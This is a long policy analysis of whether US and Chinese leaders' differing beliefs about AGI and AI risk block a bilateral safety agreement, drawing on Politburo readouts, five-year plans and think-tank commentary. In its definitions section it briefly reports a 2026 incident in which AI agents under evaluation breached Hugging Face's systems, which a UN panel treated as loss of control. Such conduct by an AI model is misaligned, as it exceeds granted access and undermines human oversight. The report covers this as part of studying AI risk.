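# What American and Chinese leaders believe about transformative AI, and whether the difference blocks an agreement

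## Why leaders' beliefs about AI matter for an agreement between the United States and China

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2024 their officials have talked, with interruptions, about managing its dangers together, and President Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed this at their summits in 2026. Officials have so far announced understandings on further talks, a channel for reporting serious incidents and human involvement in military decisions. They have not announced a joint limit on how powerful a system a company may build.

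One explanation for the lack of limits on dangerous AI is what leaders believe. Both the United States and China might gain from limits, because a disaster that begins in one country can reach the other. But limits cost money and perhaps reduce military advantage, and leaders will accept these losses only to prevent a danger that they think about and believe is real. If one country's leaders hardly think about the danger, or about very advanced AI at all, they see the losses but not the benefit, and refuse a deal they would have accepted if they shared their counterparts' view.

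An agreement might bar companies in both countries from training a system above a certain size until outside testers have examined their last one. A president who puts the chance of an AI disaster at one in ten may consider that a small burden. A president who has never thought about such a disaster would see a rule that slows down his own companies, and the deal needs both presidents' signatures. He might still sign in exchange for something he wants, such as chips or lower tariffs, so a deal could still be possible, but the other side would have to offer more.

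Experts in both countries accept that limits on AI could benefit both sides. Researchers at CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argue that some of the gravest AI risks cross borders and that no country can manage them alone. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, urged the two governments to discuss loss of control over AI and ways to moderate the speed of its development, but warned against expecting a treaty from the first session. Neither institution speaks for its country's leaders.

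The claim that American and Chinese leaders think differently about AI usually rests on their views of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match skilled people at most intellectual work. China's top leaders have not yet made AGI a national priority or target, according to The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business and politics. By contrast, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Washington policy circles adopted the ideas that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently.

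That contrast concerns AGI and does not extend to views of AI's dangers. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump, speaking in Shenzhen in November 2026, called the technology "almost completely good", conceded that it had some bad elements, and opposed any global regulation that would control or stifle it. Xi told him at the same summit that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Public remarks are poor evidence of private beliefs, but these are enough to make it unsafe to assume that the Chinese side worries less.

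"What a leader believes about AI" can refer to four things: how soon they expect very advanced AI, how much they think it would change, how dangerous they think it is, and how much attention they give it. These can vary independently. A leader can expect enormous change but little danger, or believe the danger is real but spend almost no time on it. The priority an issue gets, as distinct from beliefs about it, is called salience.

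### What the terms mean

People who argue about whether a government "believes in AGI" often mean different things by AGI. The most useful definition for comparing governments is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. This is a much stronger notion than "general-purpose AI". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with expert advisers from over 30 countries, defines that term as any system that can perform a wide variety of tasks, which includes ordinary chatbots. The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, so a Chinese official who endorses it may have in mind a machine that equals human experts or merely a versatile product.

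Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. The distinction matters because of China, whose policymakers care more about efficient models and wide adoption than about a race to AGI, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. They may expect AI to remake their economy without expecting a single machine that equals people at nearly everything.

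Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, but since 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or "SI", for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to White House officials in September, the two leaders had agreed to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that "SI" must not launch major military operations by itself, he is talking about ordinary military software as well as more advanced AI. An American statement about "SI" is therefore not evidence that the speaker expects machines to surpass people.

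Catastrophic AI risk is the chance of mass harm from AI through misuse, accident or loss of control. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Misplaced trust in AI is enough to cause an accident. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He expects deadly mistakes to recur until a catastrophic one forces a rethink. He also said analysts still lack concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or widens a war, so how one bad recommendation could lead to mass death remains largely conjecture.

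Loss of control has a recent and much better documented example. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that pursue a task through many steps on their own) breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports the findings of a scientific panel, created by the UN General Assembly, that examined the case. The panel defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, limit or shut down an autonomous system. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that three conditions had come together outside the laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused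 to treat that uncertainty as reassurance.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control more narrowly, as advanced systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", whether by accident, by someone's deliberate choice or through a gradual shift of influence from people to machines. People stopped the Hugging Face breach, so by this definition it was at most a warning. The Chinese word for loss of control, 失控 (*shikong*), is broader and can cover ordinary technical failure or social disorder. An American and a Chinese official could both sincerely say they fear loss of control but have different events in mind.

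### Who decides in China

In China, the Communist Party makes the decisions and the government carries them out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, the Party leader outranks the government counterpart at every level, down to small towns. Xi has been General Secretary, the Party's top post, since 2012, and he also chairs the commission that oversees the armed forces. The seven-member Politburo Standing Committee is the country's highest decision-making body. It is part of the 23-member Politburo, which is part of the 205-member Central Committee. The State Council, China's cabinet, runs the ministries under Premier Li Qiang, the Party's second-ranking official. The legislature, the National People's Congress, enacts laws and approves budgets and national plans, but the Party controls the lists of candidates for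 delegate.

This hierarchy helps show how much weight a Chinese text carries. The Central Committee meets in full at least once a year, in a session called a plenum, and its decisions there commit the whole Party. A five-year plan sets the country's development goals. The Central Committee adopts proposals for the plan at a plenum, the State Council drafts the full text, and the legislature approves it in March. Ministries and provinces then write their own plans to match, so goals in the five-year plan attract money and ambitious officials more easily than goals outside it.

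A Politburo study session does not oblige anyone to act. An outside expert lectures the leaders, and then the General Secretary speaks. But a session can reveal more about what Xi thinks than a plan drafted by hundreds of officials, because it puts his own remarks on a chosen subject on record. The record is usually a readout, an official summary that Party staff prepare for publication.

Below Xi, no single official is responsible for AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes how the work is divided. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has influence over the cyberspace regulator, which clears generative AI services. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, helps coordinate the large state research programmes, and another vice premier, He Lifeng, runs trade negotiations with the United States. The foreign ministry represents China in AI talks but lacks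 the rank and the technical staff to direct any of these bodies.

Asia Society concludes that much depends on which officials can make advanced AI "legible to Xi". So we may learn little about the Standing Committee's views from a Chinese diplomat who speaks eloquently about AI risk, and Xi's silence on a danger may mean only that nobody with access to him has explained it.

### Who decides in the United States

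An American president can direct the agencies, issue executive orders and negotiate with foreign leaders on his own. He needs Congress for money and for most new obligations on private companies, and he needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Members of Congress can also hinder policies they dislike through hearings, investigations and oversight, though Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told VOA that Trump's preferences and White House decisions would remain influential even after the midterm elections. Individual members cannot bind anyone by themselves, so when Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called in November 2026 for a ban on artificial superintelligence, her statement was evidence only of her own view and perhaps that of part of her party.

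Authority over AI is as scattered in the US executive branch as it is in China. Bessent runs the AI talks with Beijing because they grew out of the trade negotiations, although the Treasury has little history with AI. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most expertise in the government in testing advanced models, but Asia Society stresses that it is not a regulator. Companies let it test their models voluntarily, and it cannot stop a release. The National Security Agency has more influence within the government, but its main job is intelligence.

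Trump's executive order of June 2026 encourages developers of the most capable models to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, mainly for classified tests of hacking ability. Participation is also voluntary. If Trump promised Xi that no American company would release a certain kind of model untested, he would first have to find an agency with the power to enforce that promise.

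Advisory commissions are outside this chain of command. Congress creates them to hold hearings and publish recommendations, which neither Congress nor the president has to follow. The best known in this field is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 urged Congress to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. A commission's report is good evidence of its members' views but much weaker evidence of a president's.

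### AI in late 2026

Leaders react to AI as it is now, and it has advanced quickly. By May 2026, the AI company Anthropic was using its model, Claude, to write more than 80 percent of the code it merged, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly warned that their strongest unreleased models may become too capable to release safely. No company has yet built a system that designs its own successors without human help.

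American AI companies are ahead of Chinese ones. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines many tests into one score. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

Scores like these are hard to interpret, so analysts convert them into time. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from figures by the research group Epoch AI, which show Chinese models trailing American ones by about seven months on average. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from December, puts the lag at six and a half months. The ChinaTalk article would add about two months, because American companies often hold back their best models while Chinese companies tend to rush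 theirs out. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could reach nine months as American officials close loopholes in chip rental and American companies guard against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October in the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. But the score of 47 against 65 is a gap of about 28 percent. Some of the difference comes from the choice of test and date, and some of the rest may come from national pride. A leader whose staff show him only one of these figures will misjudge either how urgently he needs to catch up or how safely he can slow down.

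Estimates of the resources behind the models also vary. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports that a Chinese research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a think tank, projected about $220 billion of AI spending in China for 2026, roughly a quarter of the $840 billion it projected for the United States. The ratio falls to about an eighth if only capital spending by the big technology firms is counted, and the leading American companies have roughly 16 times the computing power of their Chinese rivals.

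How much the United States would gain from an agreement depends partly on how far ahead of China it is in AI. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", which is an argument against slowing down unless China does too. According to a ChinaTalk article, however, Chinese developers gain much of their speed by following close behind American ones and would otherwise trail by 13 to 14 months, so an American slowdown would slow them as well. Limits on computing power would still use up a sizable part of the lead, but probably not all of it. If that is right, the United States could regulate its own companies without a deal, and Chinese leaders' inattention to AI would do less damage than the argument that their beliefs matter implies. The estimate relies on scarce evidence about how much Chinese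 developers gain from distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones.

### Two questions

Other things besides unequal belief could also prevent an agreement. Two equally frightened governments could fail to agree because neither trusts the other to comply, or because neither has anyone able to carry out what its leaders sign. Asia Society analysts come close to the second explanation, finding that in both countries the people who understand advanced models are not the people with authority. Evidence that Xi and Trump see AI differently would therefore not show that this difference caused the deadlock. What does each leadership believe about advanced AI, how much attention does it pay to the subject, and does the difference between them block a deal that both would otherwise accept?

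## How to tell what a leader believes from what a government publishes

Outsiders can't observe what Xi or Trump believes about AI. They have to infer it from speeches, plans, budgets and summaries of meetings, which officials usually write for some purpose other than recording their leader's opinion. A document may also be good evidence about one part of a leader's outlook and useless about another, so we have to ask separately how near he thinks AGI is, how much he thinks it would change the world, how likely he thinks a catastrophe is and how much attention he gives the issue.

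Even in a single text, a leader may predict great change from AI without writing much about it or saying when AGI will arrive. In April 2025 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published a long essay on national security in *Qiushi*, the Party's main journal of theory. According to *AI Safety in China #20*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, Chen thought AI was developing explosively and could reshape civilisation and the global balance of power, and he wanted better ways of assessing its risks. But he gave AI only part of one paragraph, in an essay that also covered terrorism, espionage and Taiwan, and in those remarks he did not forecast when AGI would arrive.

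A leader can also fear one danger from AI and not another. *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) is a translation of the readout of a Politburo session on the internet by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET's analysts concluded that Xi saw AI more as a help than as a threat to the Party's control of online discussion. He could hold that view and still fear an engineered pandemic.

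It is easier to count how often leaders discuss AI than to establish what they believe about it, but how much attention the count shows depends on the comparison. People's Daily Online's official list, *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, has 24 Politburo study sessions between October 2022 and April 2026, one of them on AI. Employment, religion and border defence also got one each. Yet AI was the only science topic that the Politburo had ever studied twice, as Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025) pointed out. In February 2026 Premier Li Qiang held a separate State Council session on AI, where he called for more innovation and wider use, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026). An agreement on catastrophic risk depends mostly on how much attention leaders give to the chance that AI causes a disaster,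 and they can give that chance almost none while giving AI a great deal of attention as an industry.

### Ranking the evidence

From strongest to weakest, the usual kinds of evidence are roughly these:

1. Private statements that later become public. Leaders have less reason to perform in front of colleagues. But such statements are rare and late, and somebody chooses which ones to release. Xi's speech at a study session in November 2015 appeared in full only in August 2020. Gore (2020), in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*, links the timing to Xi's effort to bring the Party back to Marxism.
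2. The leader's own public words. Here the audience matters. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that one of China's top seven officials warned of unrestrained AI competition at Davos, where he was speaking to foreigners. Xi (2026), in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*, asked an international conference in Shanghai how people should live with machines that begin to think.
3. Binding plans and laws. These direct money and officials' careers, but many people draft them, and a leader may care little about any one clause.
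4. Money spent. Budgets are hard to fake but easy to misinterpret. A large budget for chips would suit a government that expects AGI, one that wants better factories, or one that fears American sanctions.
5. Advisory reports. A think tank under China's science ministry published an article in March 2025 warning that AI could help people design bioweapons. We can infer that the warning was available to officials, not that they accepted it.
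6. Experts' views. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have drafted a model AI law with protection for whistleblowers. Concordia AI considers it influential but stresses that it is not a government draft.
7. Company statements. Companies have customers to win and regulators to satisfy.

This order ranks sources by distance from the leader, not by sincerity. A leader's speech can be weaker evidence of his beliefs than a budget he only approved, because he gave up nothing by making the speech.

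### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal of a belief is an action that someone who did not hold the belief would be reluctant to take. Either is evidence of a leader's belief to the extent that a leader who holds the belief is more likely to send the message or take the action than one who does not.

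Suppose we think there is a 50 percent chance that a leader is worried about an AI catastrophe. Suppose also that a worried leader would call the risks grave 90 percent of the time, and that an unworried one who wants to look responsible would do so 60 percent of the time. If he calls the risks grave, our estimate that he is worried should rise from 50 to 60 percent. Now suppose he instead halts a large national AI project for six months. If a worried leader would do that 30 percent of the time and an unworried one 2 percent of the time, our estimate should rise from 50 to about 94 percent.

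Inaction is weak evidence. With these invented numbers, our estimate should fall only to about 42 percent if the leader halts nothing, because most worried leaders would not have halted a project either.

When Xi speaks to his own officials, they act on what he says, so careless remarks would have consequences for him. *The CCP's Shifting Priorities* (Hart 2021) found that senior ministry officials often study his speeches from Politburo sessions, and that a 2021 government policy on blockchain cited his remarks at a 2019 session. Praise for safety in a Politburo speech is therefore better evidence of what he believes than the same praise at an international conference, though weaker evidence than a law that delays a product.

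Costly signals show that a government wants something badly, but often not why. The chip budget is an obvious example.

### Ways to go wrong

Leaders' silence on a subject is easy to mistake for disbelief. *The Chinese Politburo Hits the Books* (Saunders, 2007) examines 32 study sessions held under Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor. None dealt with Taiwan, corruption, popular protest or relations with the United States, though Hu clearly cared about Taiwan. A subject may be missing because it is too sensitive, another body handles it, or the leaders do not care about it.

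Slogans, by contrast, can suggest a worry that the speaker may not have. Chen ended his remarks on AI with a call for "safe, reliable, and controllable" technology, and Concordia AI took this as a hint that he worried about losing control of it. But Xi had used the same formula in October 2018, so Chen may have been repeating approved language. "Controllable" (可控) also has another meaning. In 自主可控, a phrase Chinese officials apply to chips and software, it means free of dangerous dependence on foreigners, as the editor explains in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. A search of Chinese documents for "controllable" would therefore turn up many worries about American suppliers.

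Outsiders can also see more of the American debate about AI than of the Chinese one. American officials and legislators argue about AI in hearings, interviews and leaks. China's Politburo does not normally publish its lectures or discussions, though the national legislature did publish the lecture on AI that its leading members heard in 2018 (Tan 2018, in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). If we counted statements about AGI or catastrophe, we would find a gap between the two countries even if their leaders held identical views.

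Finally, people below the leadership do not speak for it. In February 2025 Lu Chuanying, a scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai, argued in a Party-run journal that the existential risks of AI belonged on the national security agenda. Two months later Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, published a long account of its safety work that, according to Concordia AI, did not discuss catastrophic risks. Someone could use either example to claim that China is or is not worried. The American commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI does not speak for American leaders either.

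### The study sessions of 2018 and 2025

By April 2026 the Politburo had held two study sessions on AI, on 31 October 2018 and 25 April 2025. Xi spoke at both, and Xinhua, the state news agency, published a readout of each, so we can compare the two texts closely.

*The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* (Lu 2007) describes how the Party prepared the sessions under Hu, who started them in 2002. A Party research office selected the topic, and a ministry assembled a team of researchers, who usually had three months to write the lectures. Party staff approved the text and attended two or three dress rehearsals, where they advised the lecturers on volume, tone and pace. The session took about two hours, and the General Secretary was supposed to speak for ten minutes of it. Saunders noticed that Xinhua published Hu's remarks within 24 hours and inferred that staff had probably written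 them beforehand.

Xinhua's report of the April 2025 session is dated the day after it, so the same probably applies to Xi. Gore thinks that under Xi the sessions have become more a way to signal policy than to learn. Xi probably gives final approval of the topic, so the choice is good evidence of what he thinks is important. The speech is good evidence of what he wants officials to hear, but not of how he reacted to the lecture.

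Gao Wen, a Peking University professor who sat on the committee advising on China's 2017 national AI plan, lectured the Politburo in 2018. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who works on computer vision and pattern recognition, gave the 2025 lecture. He had rarely discussed large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in public. Helen Toner of CSET, writing in the DigiChina collection, took his selection as a sign that the Politburo was not especially interested in the newest developments.

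An anonymous author in ChinaTalk concluded instead that Xi seemed to choose experts who took risk seriously. Gao had co-written a 2021 paper on the security risks of AGI, and Zheng had warned that technology could cause disasters. Both interpretations of Zheng could be right, since he might care about safety and still have little interest in chatbots. The point about Gao is weaker, because his paper came out three years after he lectured to the Politburo.

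#### What Xi stressed

In 2018 Xi wanted scientists to explore new areas and China to be among the leaders in AI theory. He listed uses for AI in industry, medicine, schools, policing and government services. He also wanted China to control the core technologies itself, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), but did not name chips.

By 2025 Xi was more specific, telling officials to concentrate on mastering high-end chips and foundational software, according to CSET's translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The headline now included self-reliance and practical application. By then the United States and its allies had been restricting China's access to advanced semiconductors for more than two years. The full Chinese text, which the newsletter Sinocism printed alongside an English version, also contains an admission that China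 still had weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. CSET's translation omits that sentence, so someone who read only that version would think Xi slightly more confident than he was.

Most of the speech was about developing AI and spreading it through the economy. Xi promised tax breaks, government purchasing and AI education at every level of schooling. He closed with international cooperation, which the 2018 readout did not mention, and offered to help poorer countries build their own AI capabilities.

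#### One paragraph on risk

Xi devoted one paragraph to the dangers of AI, saying that it brought unprecedented opportunities and also unprecedented risks and challenges. He asked officials to speed up laws and ethical rules, and to build systems for monitoring the technology, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. In 2018 he had asked for laws and ethical principles, research on legal, ethical and social issues, and analysis and prevention of "potential risks", but he had not mentioned monitoring, warning or emergency systems. Concordia AI believes that the Chinese government had never before used the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" about AI.

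But one adjective is weak evidence of new alarm. The sentence pairs "unprecedented" opportunities (前所未有) with "unprecedented" risks (前所未遇), and the two Chinese words differ by a single character. The drafter could have chosen the second word for symmetry.

Xi's April 2025 request for monitoring, warning and emergency systems is better evidence, because officials can carry it out. Ethics guidelines from 2021 and an emergency plan revised in February 2025 had already referred to similar mechanisms. Xi repeated the request word for word in a January 2026 speech on future industries, which the Party printed months later (Xi 2026, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业*). In that speech he linked it to risks that included technology getting out of control (技术失控), whereas in April 2025 he had named no particular risk.

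#### Silence on AGI

AGI and superintelligence do not appear in the 2025 Politburo readout, but this is only weak evidence that Xi dismissed AGI. Toner pointed out that large language models, generative AI and AI agents are missing too, and Xi was certainly paying attention to large models. The Chinese company DeepSeek had impressed the world with its models a few months before, and four days after the session Xi visited a Shanghai centre for start-ups that concentrated on developing and applying large models.

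Chinese state media could also discuss AGI. A 2025 commentary on the state-run site Huanqiu argued that large models had laid the foundation for 通用人工智能, a term that scholars disagree about translating as AGI. Ordinary Party study covered large models too. In May, the weekly reading in Beijing Normal University's *理论学习周报* (2025) included a *People's Daily* article on developing them.

#### How specialists read it

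Specialists who read the same few paragraphs disagreed about what Xi wanted. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought his emphasis on application confirmed that China hoped to win by adopting AI widely rather than by racing to AGI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, who focused on the chips, thought Chinese leaders probably saw falling behind as an existential threat, and increasingly sensed that the United States meant to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage over them. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thought policymakers tacitly supported AGI, as long as it was useful to the economy and had basic safety mechanisms.

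The readout doesn't settle whether Xi is aiming for wider adoption or more powerful models, because better chips would help with both. According to a ChinaTalk article, his focus on applications rules out a single technological goal, but his plans for computing power and data would also suit a push towards general intelligence.

Analysts also disagreed about the significance of Xi's paragraph on AI safety. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date and expected regulation soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI agreed that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual in such a document, but thought Xi had amplified existing policy, not changed it. They considered it plausible, but unconfirmed, that the Politburo had discussed the dangers of the most advanced systems. The comparison with 2018 supports their view that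 policy had not changed, because Xi kept the old formula about safe and controllable AI and added more detailed instructions.

The sharpest disagreement was over Xi's remark that AI could be an "international public good". Singer thought Xi had borrowed the phrase from international safety statements, which had called AI safety a global public good, and took this as a sign that foreign safety ideas could take root in China. The ChinaTalk author noticed that Xi had applied the phrase to AI itself, not AI safety, and thought he was advertising Chinese technology to developing countries. The Chinese text supports the ChinaTalk reading, since the rest of the paragraph is about cooperation, technical help and common standards, although Xi's drafters may still have found the phrase in the safety literature.

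#### What the session can prove

The 2025 session is strong evidence that Xi gave AI high priority, because he probably approved the topic and the Politburo had studied no other technology twice. It is also reasonable evidence that he expected AI to change a great deal, since he called it a strategic technology that was profoundly changing how people work and live. But he had been at least as emphatic in 2018, when he said it was affecting the structure of international politics, so the later speech does not show that his expectations had grown.

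On the dangers of AI, the session proves only that Xi was willing to tell officials that the risks were serious and that they should prepare for them. He may have meant runaway systems, or he may have meant fraud, unemployment and online dissent. The readout gives no probability of mass harm and no date for AGI. It also doesn't show what the rest of the Politburo thought, since Xinhua reported only that they listened carefully and joined the discussion.

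The ChinaTalk author expected the leadership's actions, rather than its statements, to show whether it was serious about risk. In July 2024 the Central Committee promised a system for supervising AI safety. Nine months later, the author judged that the promise had not yet produced anything of substance.

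## Whether China's leaders are pursuing AGI

The dispute over whether China's leaders want AGI starts with how to translate 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for it. The first two characters, 通用 (*tongyong*), can mean "general", as in a person's general intelligence, or "general-purpose", as in a tool with many uses. An official who promotes it in the first sense shares the ambition of the leading American AI companies, while one who promotes it in the second sense is calling for something no more ambitious than better software.

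### One phrase in three texts

The State Council used the phrase in its New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, a year after AlphaGo, a program from the British company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The plan called for China to match its competitors by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025 and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030, according to the OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the plan to economic policy, saying leaders wanted new sources of growth and hoped state direction would help close the technological gap with the United States.

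The term 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence") appears once in the plan, in a proposal for research on "data-driven" mathematical models and theory. The wording is so compressed that "general" could describe the models and not the intelligence. On either reading, the plan makes this a research topic and not one of its dated goals.

At a regular meeting in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo stressed the development of 通用人工智能 and of an "innovation ecosystem" around it. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic about China's AGI ambitions, identifies this as the first time top leaders had used the term.

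A couple of months later *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, printed an article explaining it, as state media often do after a big announcement. The author contrasted AI that does one task with AI that does many. ChinaTalk's sceptic and Kyle Chan of Brookings, in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), both conclude that the Politburo meant general-purpose AI. But in the passage Chan quotes, the author also calls it "strong AI" (强人工智能), an older name for machines with human-like intelligence, and describes a system that draws inferences as a person does. He seems to have meant something closer to AGI than Chan concludes. The article lacks urgency, though, because the author thought the technology was still at an early stage.

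Officials did not act as if the Politburo had ordered a race. The industry ministry included 通用人工智能 in a funding round with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects aimed to build data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of about 100,000.

The phrase returned in the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026. The drafters encouraged innovation in multimodal AI (systems that handle images and sound as well as text), AI agents, embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world) and swarm intelligence, then added 探索通用人工智能发展路径. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) translated this as "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence".

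In DigiChina's collection of comments, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), specialists again disagreed about the translation. Triolo wrote that the planners wanted to explore AGI. Costigan translated the same words as "general-purpose AI", because the Chinese term describes how widely people can use the tool rather than how human its intelligence is.

The text around the phrase supports Triolo. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the drafters go on to promote "general-purpose large models" (通用大模型) as a separate item. If 通用人工智能 also meant general-purpose AI, they would have listed much the same thing twice. Qian thinks "general-purpose" was a safe translation in 2017 but no longer is. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan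 the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

But to "explore" AGI is to study it, and the drafters set no date or numerical target. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* noted that AGI got less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, and took this as a sign that the drafters did not understand what they were writing about. They may simply have thought AGI was far away. Costigan noticed that the government's annual work report, submitted the same week, omitted AGI, and inferred that officials saw it as a goal for later years. AI in general came up 52 times in the new plan, against six in the 2021 plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another contributor to the collection.

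In May 2023 Beijing's city government had already proposed "exploring new paths" to 通用人工智能, in almost the same Chinese. The 2026 document ranks higher, and the whole government has to follow it, so a laboratory that wants money for AGI research can now cite it.

### The case that AGI is central to the strategy

Five months before the plan, Johnson (2025) made the boldest claim about Beijing's intentions, arguing in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that AGI had moved from a distant research aim in 2017 to an explicit policy goal by 2025. The article appeared in China Brief, a publication of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington.

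His best evidence is that the Chinese state funds work that its own scientists describe as AGI research. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Its director, Zhu Songchun, had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, to build "general intelligent agents" with the core mental abilities of people. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024. In April 2025 Shanghai invited proposals for AGI research in five areas, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

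Johnson is less convincing about the leadership. He claims that the State Council made AGI-linked targets national policy in its August 2025 guidelines for spreading AI through the economy. The passages he quotes are about agents, scientific models and an "intelligent economy", and none contains 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI. The term is also missing from his quotation from a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry, where officials discussed general-purpose large models. He treats the 2017 plan as the first definition of the goal, but then writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 had not yet used the term. He connects these texts to AGI by assuming that Party leaders include it when they say "frontier". On that assumption, almost any speech in favour of advanced research would confirm his thesis.

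Johnson argues more convincingly that adoption and AGI research support each other, because wide use of AI brings in money and political support for the research. American companies also sell chatbots to pay for their work on AGI. On this view, Beijing's enthusiasm for practical uses doesn't prove that it is indifferent to AGI, though many analysts treat it as proof.

Some of the scientists who advise the leadership expect human-level AI. Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, wrote in *People's Daily* in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI, and called the technology a commanding height in competition between great powers. Qian says that Zheng Nanning, who gave the 2025 lecture, thinks AGI requires a machine not only to process data but also to sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them.

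Zheng's definition is common in China. Hannas, Chang and Chou found in *Wuhan's AI Development*, a CSET study, that leading state-funded institutes were exploring paths to AGI in which an AI starts with values the Party has chosen and learns from experience in real environments. The researchers think the national government shares the goal. In Qian's description, a model first learns to handle images and sound as well as words, then to predict how its surroundings will change when it acts. Engineers then put it in a robot, the robot tries things, and the results go back into training. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who began research on embodied AI in the 1980s, expects AI to learn first from talking to people, then from acting in virtual worlds, and finally from acting in the physical world.

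This route is slower than the one American companies have in mind, in which AI writes the code for its successors and progress accelerates within a few years. A Chinese leader could sincerely support AGI research without expecting AGI during his time in office. He could also support it without thinking about AGI at all. Qian thinks the state probably funds embodied AI because of the low birth rate and the shrinking workforce. Scientists at state laboratories justify their AGI research by its usefulness to industry, so the state can fund it without any leader having decided to pursue AGI.

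### The case that Beijing is not racing

In September 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China was not racing to AGI. They judged that most of the influential policy advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI, but probably not enough to reach it. They wrote that the leaders wanted AI to help move the economy away from cheap exports, and that there was no sign of a large state project to build AGI.

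Chan reached the same conclusion in February 2026 for three reasons. First, Chinese officials are unsure that today's methods will lead to AGI, and their documents set timetables for adopting AI but not for a sudden leap in its abilities. Second, they do not seem to think that the first country to reach AGI would win permanently. At a conference at Tsinghua, Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, argued that Chinese teams quickly copy and sometimes surpass a method once someone has proved that it works. Third, officials treat AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which nobody won.

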